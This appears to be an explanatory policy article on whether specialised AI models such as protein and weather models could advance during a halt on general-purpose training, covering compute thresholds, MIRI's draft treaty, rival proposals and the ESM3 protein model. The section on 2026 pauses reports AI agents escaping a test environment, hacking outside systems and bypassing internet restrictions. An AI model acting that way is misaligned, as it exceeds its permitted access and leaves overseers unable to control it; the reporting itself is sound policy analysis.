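# Specialised AI models during a halt on general-purpose training: what could still advance

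## What a halt would stop and what it would leave running

A halt is an agreed or imposed stop on training more capable general-purpose AI models. General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. Specialised models serve one domain or family of tasks, such as predicting the shapes of proteins, forecasting the weather, controlling a robot or proving theorems. Proposals for a halt usually allow specialised models, either because their definitions do not cover them or because they include a carve-out, a written exception for an activity the halt would otherwise prohibit.

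If work on specialised models continues during a halt, the methods researchers develop could later make general-purpose models stronger. A specialised model could also become general as its developers enlarge it or widen its training data. How serious either concern is depends partly on how developers train models and what the training costs.

### Training and its cost

These models are neural networks, which pass data through layers of simple connected units. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, explains that when such a network makes mistakes during training, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between units. These strengths, called weights or parameters, are stored as numbers in a file, and anyone with a copy of the file can run the model or train it further.

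Training has two main stages. In pre-training, the first and largest run, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples, from which it picks up general patterns. A language model at this stage practises predicting the next token (a word or part of one). Pre-training a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to Bengio and colleagues. Post-training is any training after that. Developers may fine-tune the model on examples from one field, such as radiological images, or use reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a scoring rule rewards or penalises the attempt, and the algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely. This method suits mathematics and programming well because a computer can check many of the answers.

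The usual measure of a training run's size is the number of arithmetic steps it takes, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. For language models there is a simple rule of thumb:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six counts the operations per parameter for each training token. Processing the token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to change each parameter afterwards takes about four more operations. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that favours an international ban on building superintelligence, has drafted a treaty whose *Summary* gives 10^24 FLOP as the level above which all training would be illegal. A hypothetical protein model with one billion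 parameters and 100 billion training tokens would need 6 × 10^20 FLOP, around a ten-thousandth of the language model's total.

The rule has limits that matter if it is written into law. Some networks use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so only those parameters count. Others run the same parameters over one input many times, so the rule underestimates their compute. Reinforcement learning fits the rule badly because the model has to generate many attempts before the algorithm can learn from them, and generating them also uses compute.

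Bengio and colleagues report that earlier improvements in general-purpose models came largely from bigger models, more data and more compute in pre-training, but that since January 2025 they have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. A halt that applied only to large pre-training runs would therefore still allow much of the work that has recently improved models.

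### Where "general-purpose" ends

Defining the difference between a chatbot and a weather model is much harder than telling them apart. European Union law defines a general-purpose model by its generality and by the range of distinct tasks it can perform competently. Bengio and colleagues use similar words but apply them widely. Their list of general-purpose AI includes AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other biological molecules; Evo 2, a model of genomes; and several robot-control and video-generating models. They include the biological models because researchers can adapt such models to many tasks. For example, a model that learned to predict protein structure also helps researchers predict how proteins interact, find where small molecules bind and design certain peptides.

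If the term is used that way, a halt on general-purpose models would cover most of the systems that advocates of a carve-out want to protect. The disagreement is about how far apart two tasks must be to count as different. A biochemist would see predicting a protein's shape and predicting what binds to it as two tasks, while someone worried about machines that can plan, persuade and write software would see them as nearly the same task.

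Whether a halt covers a specialised model depends on which of four tests its drafters choose. A hospital group might, for example, fine-tune a large language model on its radiology reports. Under a purpose test, which goes by intended use, the model is a medical tool and falls outside the halt. Under a capability test, which goes by measured abilities, it is probably still a general-purpose model, because it can still write essays and code. Under a compute test, which goes by training FLOP, the answer depends on whether the regulator counts only the hospital's small run or adds the original developer's far larger one. Under a data-breadth test, which goes by the range of material in training, it likewise depends on whether the regulator counts only the radiology reports or also the broad range of text used to train the original model.

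The hospital's model also shows that "specialised" has two different meanings. Developers train some specialised models from scratch on data from one domain, so a weather model may never have processed a sentence of English. They build others by adjusting the weights of an existing general-purpose model, called a backbone. Both kinds may do equally narrow jobs, but only those built on a backbone start out with broad abilities.

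### Three routes past a halt

Work that a halt permits could matter to general-purpose AI in three separate ways.

The least visible is method transfer, in which developers of general-purpose models adopt a technique that originated in a specialised one, such as a network design, a training algorithm or a way of generating practice problems. The technique spreads through papers, code and people changing jobs, and the specialised model need not become any broader. During a strict halt, the technique might have no immediate effect, because nobody could lawfully use it to train a stronger general-purpose model. But developers could use it once the halt ended, and anyone who broke the rules could use it sooner. It might also make a forbidden training run small enough to hide.

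Growth into generality happens when developers scale up a specialised model or add new kinds of data, and the model becomes competent outside its domain. For example, a robot model might start to reason about subjects unrelated to moving objects.

Further training of existing general-purpose models is also a concern, because a company could train a language model on mathematics or biology, describe the project as specialised, and end up with a model that is better at many other things. A halt on new training would not remove the models already in circulation, and Bengio and colleagues point out that developers cannot recall a model once they have released its weights for download. They also describe distillation, in which developers train one model on the outputs of a stronger one, and note that some researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Because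 distillation needs a stronger model to learn from, it spreads the best existing abilities more readily than it extends them.

People who argue about carve-outs often mistake evidence for one of these routes for evidence of another. If a training algorithm first used on a mathematics model turns up a year later in every leading chatbot, that is good evidence of method transfer, but it is not evidence that the mathematics model could have learned to hold a conversation. Similarly, a robot might obey an instruction containing words that appear nowhere in its robot training data because its model was built on a language model and had the vocabulary from the start. That would not show growth into generality. Evidence of growth would be a model trained from scratch on narrow data whose abilities outside its domain improve with scale. To see what further training does, one would compare the same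 model before and after it on tasks unrelated to the new data.

Evidence that a specialised model will stay narrow does not show that the methods developed for it will be useful only in its own field. A genome model might remain useless outside genomics however large it gets, but its engineers might still find a way to process very long sequences with less compute, which language-model developers would want to use.

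Method transfer is also the hardest of the three to weigh, because the adoption of a technique in general-purpose models does not by itself show how much the specialised work contributed. Developers of general-purpose models have large research staffs and might have found the same technique a few months later. The strongest evidence would be a comparison of general-purpose models with and without the technique, together with some reason to think that nobody else was close to finding it.

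The remedies differ too. A limit on training compute would directly restrict specialised models from growing into general ones, if that requires large training runs. It does little to stop people from using a published algorithm, and it restricts further training of an existing model only if regulators count the compute used to produce the original weights.

### Pauses in 2026

No general halt was in force in October 2026, and the United States government showed little interest in one. President Trump told reporters in late September that the country was not going to be "putting on brakes" (Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites*, 2026). The government's interventions had instead affected access to finished models. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls,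 and that OpenAI had delayed the full release of one of its models after officials raised concerns about its capabilities.

Two leading companies did stop some of their own training. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, as it explained in August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer, while smaller-scale training and evaluation continued. According to OpenAI's later *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted the large run on 28 August but still held back some smaller experimental ones.

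Anthropic paused some training after its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) reports that the company paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments on pre-release models for several weeks. An environment is a practice task and the software in which the model attempts it and receives a score. Most of the training had resumed when the post was published, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for manual review. Anthropic had also suspended outside cybersecurity testing of unreleased models, and later restarted it under new rules.

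Both companies named reinforcement learning as the thing they had stopped. Neither said that it had stopped pre-training.

OpenAI's next pause was wider. On 20 September an agent in one of its training runs got around restrictions on internet access. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quoted the company's decision to "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models (inference means running a trained model). If "with tool-use" applies to all three activities, pre-training, which involves no tools, may have continued. OpenAI's description of the restart suggests that it did. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quoted the company as having resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference on 1 October.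 The 11 days are counted from the incident, but OpenAI did not announce the wider pause until 25 September. It announced the restart on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul, discloses flaw* (2026).

None of these pauses seems to have been aimed at specialised scientific models, though this is an inference from their scope, since neither company's posts about them mention or exempt protein or weather models. The companies were worried about models that run code, use tools and reach the internet, and a model that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence does none of these things. OpenAI also did not treat narrowness as a sign of safety. Its strictest security requirements apply to work on Astra, its most capable model at the time, and to "cyber models" and all other cyber-related work. The pauses therefore offer little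 guidance on how a general halt would treat scientific models, but they show two developers drawing lines by what a model can do and what it can reach, which is closer to a capability test than to any of the other three.

They were also decisions by single companies about their own work. Anthropic distinguishes this from pacing the whole field, which it thinks would need coordination between governments and industry and some means of verification. "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of 28 July 2026, is about pacing the whole field. It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. All of them were employees of leading AI companies, including some chief executives and chief scientists. The total later passed 1,200. They ask the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and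 governance tools" for deliberately pacing the frontier of automated AI development. The signatories want the means to slow down to exist in case someone decides to use them, but the letter does not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder noted in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

The request is framed around automated AI development, not general-purpose models. Automated AI development means AI systems building better AI systems, and a specialised model for writing software or designing chips could contribute to that even if it could do little else.

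## A draft treaty that bans large training runs but permits specialised AI

None of the pauses of 2026 needed a rule for protein or weather models, but a general halt would. The fullest attempt to write one is the draft treaty that MIRI's Technical Governance Team published in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the treaty's articles with a commentary on each. The treaty aims to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, defined as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and be the first members of its Executive Council. A Coalition Technical Body would review training runs and propose rule changes, and each Council member could veto the body's decisions. Scher and colleagues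 acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist, and they describe its numbers as best guesses.

Two articles govern specialised models. Article IV limits the compute anyone may use to train any kind of model. Article VIII restricts research, but not most work on particular applications.

### Limits on training compute

Article IV prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP. The second limit mainly concerns models from before the treaty. By the authors' count, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and developers had released the weights of many of them. The treaty would leave those models in use but limit their further training.

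Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need permission. The developer reports the run in advance, submits all the training code and gives the Technical Body's staff supervised access to the data. Training cannot start until an American and a Chinese inspector at the site have both approved it in writing. During training, the Technical Body can ask for copies of the partly trained model and can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. Developers do not have to report runs below 10^22 FLOP.

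These limits are low by the industry's standards. DeepSeek-V3, a language model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The draft measures hardware in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, an AI chip that performs up to 989 trillion operations per second. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed, they would perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in two years. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that a 10^24 FLOP run costs around a million dollars. At the same price per operation, a 10^22 FLOP run would cost about $10,000, which many university laboratories could afford.

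The draft treaty's test is how much compute a model's training uses, regardless of what the model is for. A weather model and a chatbot that needed the same amount of compute would go through the same approval. Scher and colleagues count any process that adjusts a model's parameters to improve it as training. Their definition of AI is so broad that they suggest narrowing it to exclude spellcheckers and image recognition.

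MIRI would rather limit capabilities directly, but its draft treaty limits training compute because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Developers can estimate the FLOP in advance, and inspectors can check the estimate. MIRI adds that if a dangerous model already exists by the time anyone tests it, containing it may be impossible.

Article IV softens the test by allowing the Technical Body to exempt safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its Director-General considers safe. An exempt project could train above 10^24 FLOP under supervision, or could expect approval by default between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. But exemptions are discretionary, and either the United States or China could veto one. Without an exemption, a protein model that needed 2 × 10^24 FLOP would be banned, just like a language model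 of that size, even if it was used only to find new drugs.

Exemptions also make inspection harder, because inspectors have to establish that a run declared as training a medical model is really doing that. Barnett, who wrote the treaty draft with three others, thinks a halt should permit some training in narrow, safe domains, but only if monitors can verify that the chips are running nothing except the approved work (*The Closing Window*, 2026).

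Another version of the text is less strict for developers. *Article IV*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same thresholds, but a developer who hears nothing for 30 days may go ahead unless the authority has asked for more time. The Executive Council needs only a two-thirds vote to grant a carve-out. This version also has no list of approved techniques, a provision that matters a great deal for specialised research.

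### The list of approved techniques

Under the November draft, every training run above 10^22 FLOP may use only methods on the AI Technique Whitelist, which the Technical Body maintains. "Methods" covers network designs, training algorithms, ways of selecting or generating data, and ways of dividing the work among many chips, but not prompting or other techniques that leave a trained model's parameters unchanged. Inspectors check the training code against the list before the run begins.

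The list is the draft's main defence against method transfer. Suppose a team working on proteins finds a network design that learns as much as existing designs with a third of the compute. A language-model developer who read about it could not use it in a run above 10^22 FLOP, because inspectors would find an unlisted method in the code. MIRI explains that monitored runs could use algorithms that predate the treaty, but a newer algorithm would be evidence that someone had broken the research restrictions.

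The protein team also could not use its own design above 10^22 FLOP until the Technical Body approved it. The carve-outs might not help, since the text exempts no one from the list of approved methods. Scher and colleagues describe a single list for all fields, so a method approved for protein models would also be approved for language models. Inspectors could still refuse a particular language-model run, and the Technical Body could perhaps limit its approval to one domain, although the draft does not mention this. Without such a limit, the Technical Body would have to choose between holding back the protein work and letting the method spread to language models.

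### Research that would remain legal

Article VIII restricts research into training methods that would greatly raise the capabilities of general-purpose systems or cut the compute they need. It also restricts work on training across scattered, unmonitored chips, on better AI chips, and on better ways of making them. The Technical Body's Research Controls division would class each restricted activity as controlled or prohibited. States would have to monitor controlled research and open it to the division's review. Nobody could carry out, fund, teach or publish prohibited research.

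Research on specific applications is "permitted and encouraged" as long as it does not advance general cognitive capabilities. The article's examples include medical diagnostics, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and "robotics for specific tasks".

This test is based on purpose but adds a condition about effects, which is much harder to apply. A researcher who designs a network for reading genomes can honestly state its purpose at the start, but may not know whether the same design would also improve a language model until somebody tries it.

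The article and its commentary also seem to set the boundary in different places. The article restricts research on methods for training general-purpose systems, so a method for training weather models would seem to be legal even if it were useful elsewhere. But in the commentary, Scher and colleagues write that the ban would need to cover all research that might make AIs more capable or more efficient to train. Taken literally, that would include much of the technical work on specialised models.

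### Why the authors would restrict research

Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea", but they think it necessary here because AI improves through better algorithms as well as more compute, and a halt that limited only one would let the other continue. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reaches the same conclusion about this type of treaty, arguing that a compute cap alone would not pause AI development, even one below the amounts developers commonly use, because algorithms and training data would keep improving.

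The draft's authors cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen about threefold each year. The gap between the prohibited and the unmonitored range is a factor of 100. If the trend continued, the number of years until a run of 10^22 FLOP could match what 10^24 FLOP achieved at the start would be

ln(100) / ln(3) ≈ 4.2

In a little over four years, a training run that nobody has to report could produce a model as capable as one trained at the treaty's original upper limit. Barnett's estimates of the yearly improvement range from threefold to sixtyfold. At sixtyfold, this would take about 13 months.

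Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress at the usual rate. They worry that another advance this large could come with little warning. Approaches other than neural networks might need so little compute that a limit on training runs would barely affect them.

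All these rates come from a period when researchers could test their ideas in larger and larger runs. Progress would probably be slower under a halt, since nobody could lawfully try an unlisted method above 10^22 FLOP, but it is unclear by how much. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) leave the effect of research bans to future work in *How to Catch a GPU*, their study of how governments could enforce such agreements. The estimates also cover algorithmic progress as a whole, so they do not show how much of it began in specialised research, which one would want to know when deciding whether that research should continue.

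### What the list cannot reach

Training runs below 10^22 FLOP require no reports or inspections, and the list does not apply to them. The hypothetical protein model described earlier, at 6 × 10^20 FLOP, would use about a sixteenth of this allowance. A language model with three billion parameters and 550 billion training tokens would also fit under the threshold, since it would need 6 × (3 × 10^9) × (5.5 × 10^11), or 9.9 × 10^21 FLOP. A team could test a new training method on a model of that size without anyone reviewing its code. If the team was trying to improve general-purpose AI, it might well be breaking Article VIII, but the inspectors who enforce Article IV would not see the run.

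Publication is a second gap, because the treaty bans publication only of prohibited research. If a meteorological institute found a more efficient training method in a run of 10^21 FLOP, it could publish the method and the code unless the Research Controls division had already classed such work as prohibited. The division can redraw its categories later, and in urgent cases the Director-General can change them immediately for 30 days, but other people would already have read the paper.

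A covert project or a country outside the treaty could use the institute's method in a large training run immediately, and everyone else could do so after the restrictions ended. Finke, who writes about how such an agreement should end, envisages a limit that rises in steps. He warns that developers who expected a fixed-term agreement to lapse could prepare to expand before it expired. Published but unused methods would make that preparation easier, and the first runs after the halt could incorporate several years of improvements at once.

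MIRI describes the draft as a gamble that illicit research on algorithms and data, after the treaty took effect, would not be enough for anyone to build superintelligence with a small run of 10^22 FLOP. The gamble also involves lawful research, since work on specialised models could reduce the compute that general-purpose models need.

The Technical Body could respond by lowering its thresholds. Scher and colleagues expect that monitoring medium-sized runs would keep it somewhat informed about any progress made despite the restrictions. But the list keeps new methods out of the monitored runs, so monitoring them would reveal less about such progress. The monitors would learn more by testing new methods themselves or following the scientific literature.

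Governments could try to close the publication gap by restricting papers on specialised methods as well. In the United States, the nearest precedent is a 1946 law that makes certain information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produces it, even in the private sector. Scher and colleagues note that it remains unsettled whether that doctrine is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. A law against publishing a better way to train weather models would be harder to defend, because that research is far less directly connected to any weapon or catastrophe.

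### Boundaries, costs and verification

Much of the draft depends on terms it leaves undefined. Article II defines 20 terms, but "general-purpose" and "general cognitive capabilities" are not among them. The draft permits robotics for specific tasks, which presumably includes a robot that only folds laundry, but it does not specify how many household tasks the robot could learn before the research became restricted. It also permits "scientific discovery", which could describe a model that predicts the properties of crystals, or one that reads papers, forms hypotheses and plans experiments. The second would need many of the abilities the treaty is meant to hold back. The Research Controls division would settle such questions case by case. According to the paper that presents the draft, American nuclear secrecy also relies on an agency to decide what is restricted.

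The treaty's drafters accept that the halt would have costs. They hope the research restrictions will do "negligible collateral damage outside of AI", but concede that the rules may have to be fairly broad within it. That distinction is hard to maintain because biologists and meteorologists also train neural networks. A hospital that wanted to spend $10,000 on training a diagnostic model could need written approval from two governments' inspectors, and would have to let international staff examine patient data under supervision. But a specialised project that stayed below 10^22 FLOP would avoid these requirements. How much science the treaty would disrupt therefore depends on how much compute specialised models need.

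To enforce the research rules, Article IX provides for interviews with researchers, checks on where they work, and auditors inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues consider this feasible because relatively few people advance the leading models. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. These staff build general-purpose models, however. If important methods can also come from specialists in proteins or robots, inspectors would have to track a much larger group. Scher and colleagues estimate that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and that millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. They concede that a project involving only a few researchers and ordinary hardware might escape notice.

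Barnett adds that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that governments might not let foreign inspectors into classified programmes. He also says rules for human researchers would be far less effective if AI systems became able to do AI research themselves. Even so, he thinks some restrictions on research would probably be needed to hold back progress for more than a few months.

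### Higher limits in other proposals

Other proposals for a halt would set the limit on training much higher. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which specify thresholds: the MIRI draft, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), *A Narrow Path* (Andrea Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025).

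| Proposal | Training prohibited above | Licence or monitoring required above |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | not specified |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |

The highest limit, 10^27 FLOP, is a thousand times the lowest, 10^24. Aguirre estimated in March 2025 that models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini took between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP to train, so a limit of 10^27 would have allowed runs at least ten times larger. A specialised model would have needed more training compute than the largest chatbots of the time to come near that limit. Under the higher limit, specialised models would have little need for exemptions, but general-purpose models could keep growing for a while. A limit of 10^24 would stop general-purpose training at once, and the treatment of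 specialised models would depend on the exemptions.

Al Ramiah and colleagues would adjust the limit as algorithms improve. An expert panel would review it regularly, and regulators could lower it whenever a model reached a given score on a broad set of tests with less compute than earlier models had needed. Researchers could then publish what they liked. But each reduction makes violations easier to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can reliably detect a facility with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s by its cooling equipment. They base this on a single open-source study, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better. But a cluster of 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre shipping container with nothing distinctive on the outside, and at full speed it would complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in just under four months.

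### Defining the danger by a model's properties

Aguirre, a physicist, wants hard caps on compute chiefly to prevent superintelligence. Unless a cap is quite low, he considers it too blunt to rule out dangerous forms of artificial general intelligence, the stage before superintelligence. He therefore defines the systems of most concern as those that combine autonomy (the ability to act independently), generality (breadth and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). By his definition, full artificial general intelligence has all three at or above the level of the best humans. He argues that the most acute risks come from the combination, and that models lacking one of the properties are easier to manage.

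Alongside the caps, Aguirre would start with liability law, because regulation takes longer to put in place. A company whose system combined high levels of all three properties would be liable for any harm the system caused, even without fault, and in some cases executives could face criminal charges. Systems lacking at least one of the properties would have a safe harbour, under which ordinary fault-based rules would apply. A self-driving car would qualify because it is autonomous but narrow. A personal assistant with limited abilities would also qualify, as would a powerful general system that can do very little on its own initiative. AlphaFold, which Aguirre lists as narrow AI, would qualify easily because it is neither general nor autonomous.

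This works better than a purpose test for models that become more general. A robot model that became competent at unrelated tasks would lose its safe harbour, whatever its developers said it was for. Somebody would still have to decide how much breadth is too much, and Aguirre describes his categories as points on a continuous spectrum. That decision could be contested. For example, he classes MuZero, a DeepMind system that learned to play board games and Atari video games, as general-purpose, while many people would call it a specialist in games.

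The definition does not cover method transfer, because it classifies systems, not training methods. The makers of a narrow protein model would keep their safe harbour even if they published a technique that halved the cost of training a language model. Only the compute limit would then contain the consequences, and Aguirre concedes that better algorithms could force governments to keep lowering it. He writes that compute might eventually become largely irrelevant, and governments would then have to regulate by risk or capability instead.

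## ESM3: a protein model that legal definitions of general-purpose AI miss

Governments drafting a halt could start from the definitions of general-purpose AI already in their laws. Those definitions are hard to apply to ESM3, a protein model that performs many different tasks, all on proteins. Training its largest version took about a third as much compute as training the language model DeepSeek-V3. The American company EvolutionaryScale presented ESM3 in June 2024. In *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, Hayes, Rao and colleagues (2024) describe how they built it and how much compute they used to train it.

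### How ESM3 works

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, with a different letter for each of the 20 standard types. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does in a cell. ESM3 handles sequence, structure and function together by giving every position in the chain tokens for all three.

Each amino acid in the sequence becomes one token. For structure, a separate network examines each amino acid together with its nearest neighbours in space and assigns it one of 4,096 tokens, each standing for a type of local shape. A decoder can later turn a string of these tokens back into the positions of atoms. The supplement to the journal version of *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes, 2025) describes how the developers converted function into tokens. They collected written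 descriptions of proteins' roles from biological databases, drew from them a vocabulary of 68,103 keywords of one or two words, and compressed the keywords for each position into eight tokens.

During training, the software hides a random selection of tokens and the model predicts them from the rest. The training algorithm minimises

L = −E[ (1/|m|) × Σ log p(xᵢ | visible tokens) ]

where m is the set of hidden tokens, |m| is how many there are, and p is the probability the model assigns to the correct token xᵢ. The sum runs over the hidden tokens, and E stands for the average over many proteins and many random choices of what to hide. A model that gave the right amino acid a probability of 1 would incur no penalty. One that guessed evenly among 20 amino acids would incur ln(20), or about 3, each time.

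During training, the share of hidden tokens varies from a few to nearly all, so the finished model can start from any mixture of known and unknown parts. If a user supplies the sequence and hides the structure, ESM3 predicts the structure. If the user supplies the structure and hides the sequence, it generates a sequence that should fold that way. If the user supplies a few fragments of each, it designs a new protein.

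Nearly all of this runs on a standard transformer, with one extra layer for three-dimensional geometry. Hayes and colleagues note that other researchers had worked hard on special architectures for proteins, but report that the standard one worked very well. They also adopted several refinements from language models, so methods passed mainly from general-purpose AI to ESM3. Its most original parts, the structure tokens and the geometry layer, deal with the shapes of molecules and have no obvious use in a chatbot. Practical experience probably would carry over to language models, since an engineer who has kept a 98-billion-parameter transformer stable through a long training run on proteins knows much of what is needed to train one on text.

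### A designed fluorescent protein

The developers' main demonstration was a new green fluorescent protein. Proteins in this family make jellyfish and corals glow, and biologists use them as visible labels inside cells. They are hard to design because their own atoms must react to form a light-emitting group at the core, and a few random mutations usually stop the glow.

Hayes and colleagues prompted the middle-sized ESM3 to generate a protein of 229 amino acids, specifying six amino acids that the reaction needs and the shape of a short stretch around them. The model generated a structure, then a sequence to fit it, and then revised the two in turn. They call this a "chain of thought", but it contains no words, and their software discarded unpromising candidates along the way. From tens of thousands of designs, they chose 88 to make in the laboratory. One was unlike any known fluorescent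 protein, but it was 50 times dimmer than natural ones and took a week to mature. A second round, starting from that design, produced esmGFP, which after two days was about as bright as natural fluorescent proteins.

esmGFP has the same amino acid as its closest known relative at only 58% of positions. The "500 million years" in the paper's title is an estimate of how long natural evolution would need to produce that much difference. It rests on a comparison of six proteins from corals and anemones, so it is rough. The brightness is a laboratory measurement and much firmer evidence that ESM3 can design working proteins.

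### Three sizes and a misplaced figure

EvolutionaryScale trained ESM3 in three sizes. Hayes and colleagues tested them on 46 design problems. In each problem, the model had to build a protein around the amino acids that bind a particular small molecule. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of 128 attempts succeeded, and they judged success with another structure-prediction model, not in the laboratory. They then fine-tuned each model to prefer its better attempts and tested it again.

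| Parameters | Training tokens | Training FLOP | Solved before fine-tuning | Solved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | 80 billion or 320 billion (two runs) | 6.72 × 10^20 or 2.7 × 10^21 | 9.5% | 18.8% |
| 7.7 billion | 550 billion | 2.47 × 10^22 | 19.0% | 37.4% |
| 98.5 billion | 1.8 trillion | 1.07 × 10^24 | 26.8% | 65.5% |

Larger ESM3 models did better, and the gap widened after fine-tuning, but these gains were within biology. ESM3 can output amino acids, structural features and labels from fixed biological vocabularies, but it cannot write a paragraph or a computer program, and adding parameters would not change that. Its developers would have to add other kinds of data and output to make it competent outside biology.

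Protein model developers have a reason to keep scaling. Neurohive's *ESM Cambrian* reports that for ESMFold2, a later structure predictor from the same line of work, each tenfold increase in the compute used to train the underlying language model brought a similar gain in accuracy.

The compute figures matter because Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, get one of them wrong. They argue that developers of models like ESM3 should have to assess and reduce the risk that someone uses them to make biological weapons. They concentrate on the 1.4-billion-parameter version because EvolutionaryScale has released its weights and anyone can run it. They give that version's training compute as 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, a figure that Hayes and colleagues report for ESM3 "at its largest scale". The rule of thumb of six operations per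 parameter per token confirms which model it belongs to:

Smallest model, longer run: 6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (3.2 × 10^11) ≈ 2.7 × 10^21 FLOP

Largest model: 6 × (9.85 × 10^10) × (1.8 × 10^12) ≈ 1.06 × 10^24 FLOP

Using 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to train the smallest model would have required about 127 trillion tokens, or 165 passes through EvolutionaryScale's entire dataset of 771 billion tokens.

Qureshi and colleagues mistakenly write that even the smallest ESM3 model exceeds the European compute threshold of 10^23 FLOP tenfold, which would leave its lack of human language as the main obstacle to regulating it. The smallest model is about 37 times below the threshold and the middle one about four times below. Only the largest exceeds it, and EvolutionaryScale offers that model only through an interface with safety filters. The conclusion that European rules miss ESM3 still stands, and it is stronger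 for the downloadable version, which meets neither the compute nor the language criterion.

Evidence that one ESM3 model is dangerous may also not apply to the others. The middle-sized model designed esmGFP, and the smallest solved under a third as many of the binding problems as the largest after fine-tuning. According to its *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, EvolutionaryScale also removed data on viruses, along with some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents and toxins, before training the open version. Qureshi and colleagues judge that ESM3 could ease four of the seven steps towards a biological attack, but they acknowledge that these ratings are subjective and no experiment has validated them.

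### ESM3 under the European rules

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that supply general-purpose models in the EU, such as documenting how they trained them, but it does not stop anyone from training a model. Models that pose "systemic risk" carry further duties. The Act leaves open what counts as "significant generality" or "a wide range of distinct tasks", the key phrases in its definition of a general-purpose model. One of its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, adds that models should count as general if they have at least a billion parameters and were trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision. In self-supervised training, the correct answers come from the data itself, as the hidden tokens do for ESM3. All three versions of ESM3 would probably qualify by that standard.

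The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) suggest that ESM3 is not a general-purpose AI model. Under their indicative criterion, a general-purpose model is trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, as text or audio, or generate images or video from text. The guidelines give models trained to play chess or video games and models of "weather patterns or physical systems" as examples outside the definition. ESM3 is not among them, but Qureshi and colleagues think the last example closely matches it.

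The European Commission's answers to common questions say that 10^23 FLOP is typical for a model with a billion parameters and a large dataset. By the rule of thumb, such a model would need about 17 trillion training tokens to reach that total. The smallest ESM3 has more than a billion parameters but was trained on at most 320 billion tokens, so it can satisfy the recital and still fall far short of the guidelines' threshold. A compute threshold that suits language models may be too high for fields with less data.

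Neither part of the criterion is absolute. The Commission accepts that a model above the threshold may lack significant generality, and that one below it may be general enough to count. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission intends to base its enforcement on them. It planned to begin enforcing the duties, with fines, in August 2026. A company with a protein model could reasonably conclude from the guidelines that the duties do not apply to its model. However, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) finds that uncertainty remains, and advises companies to assess their models' capabilities closely.

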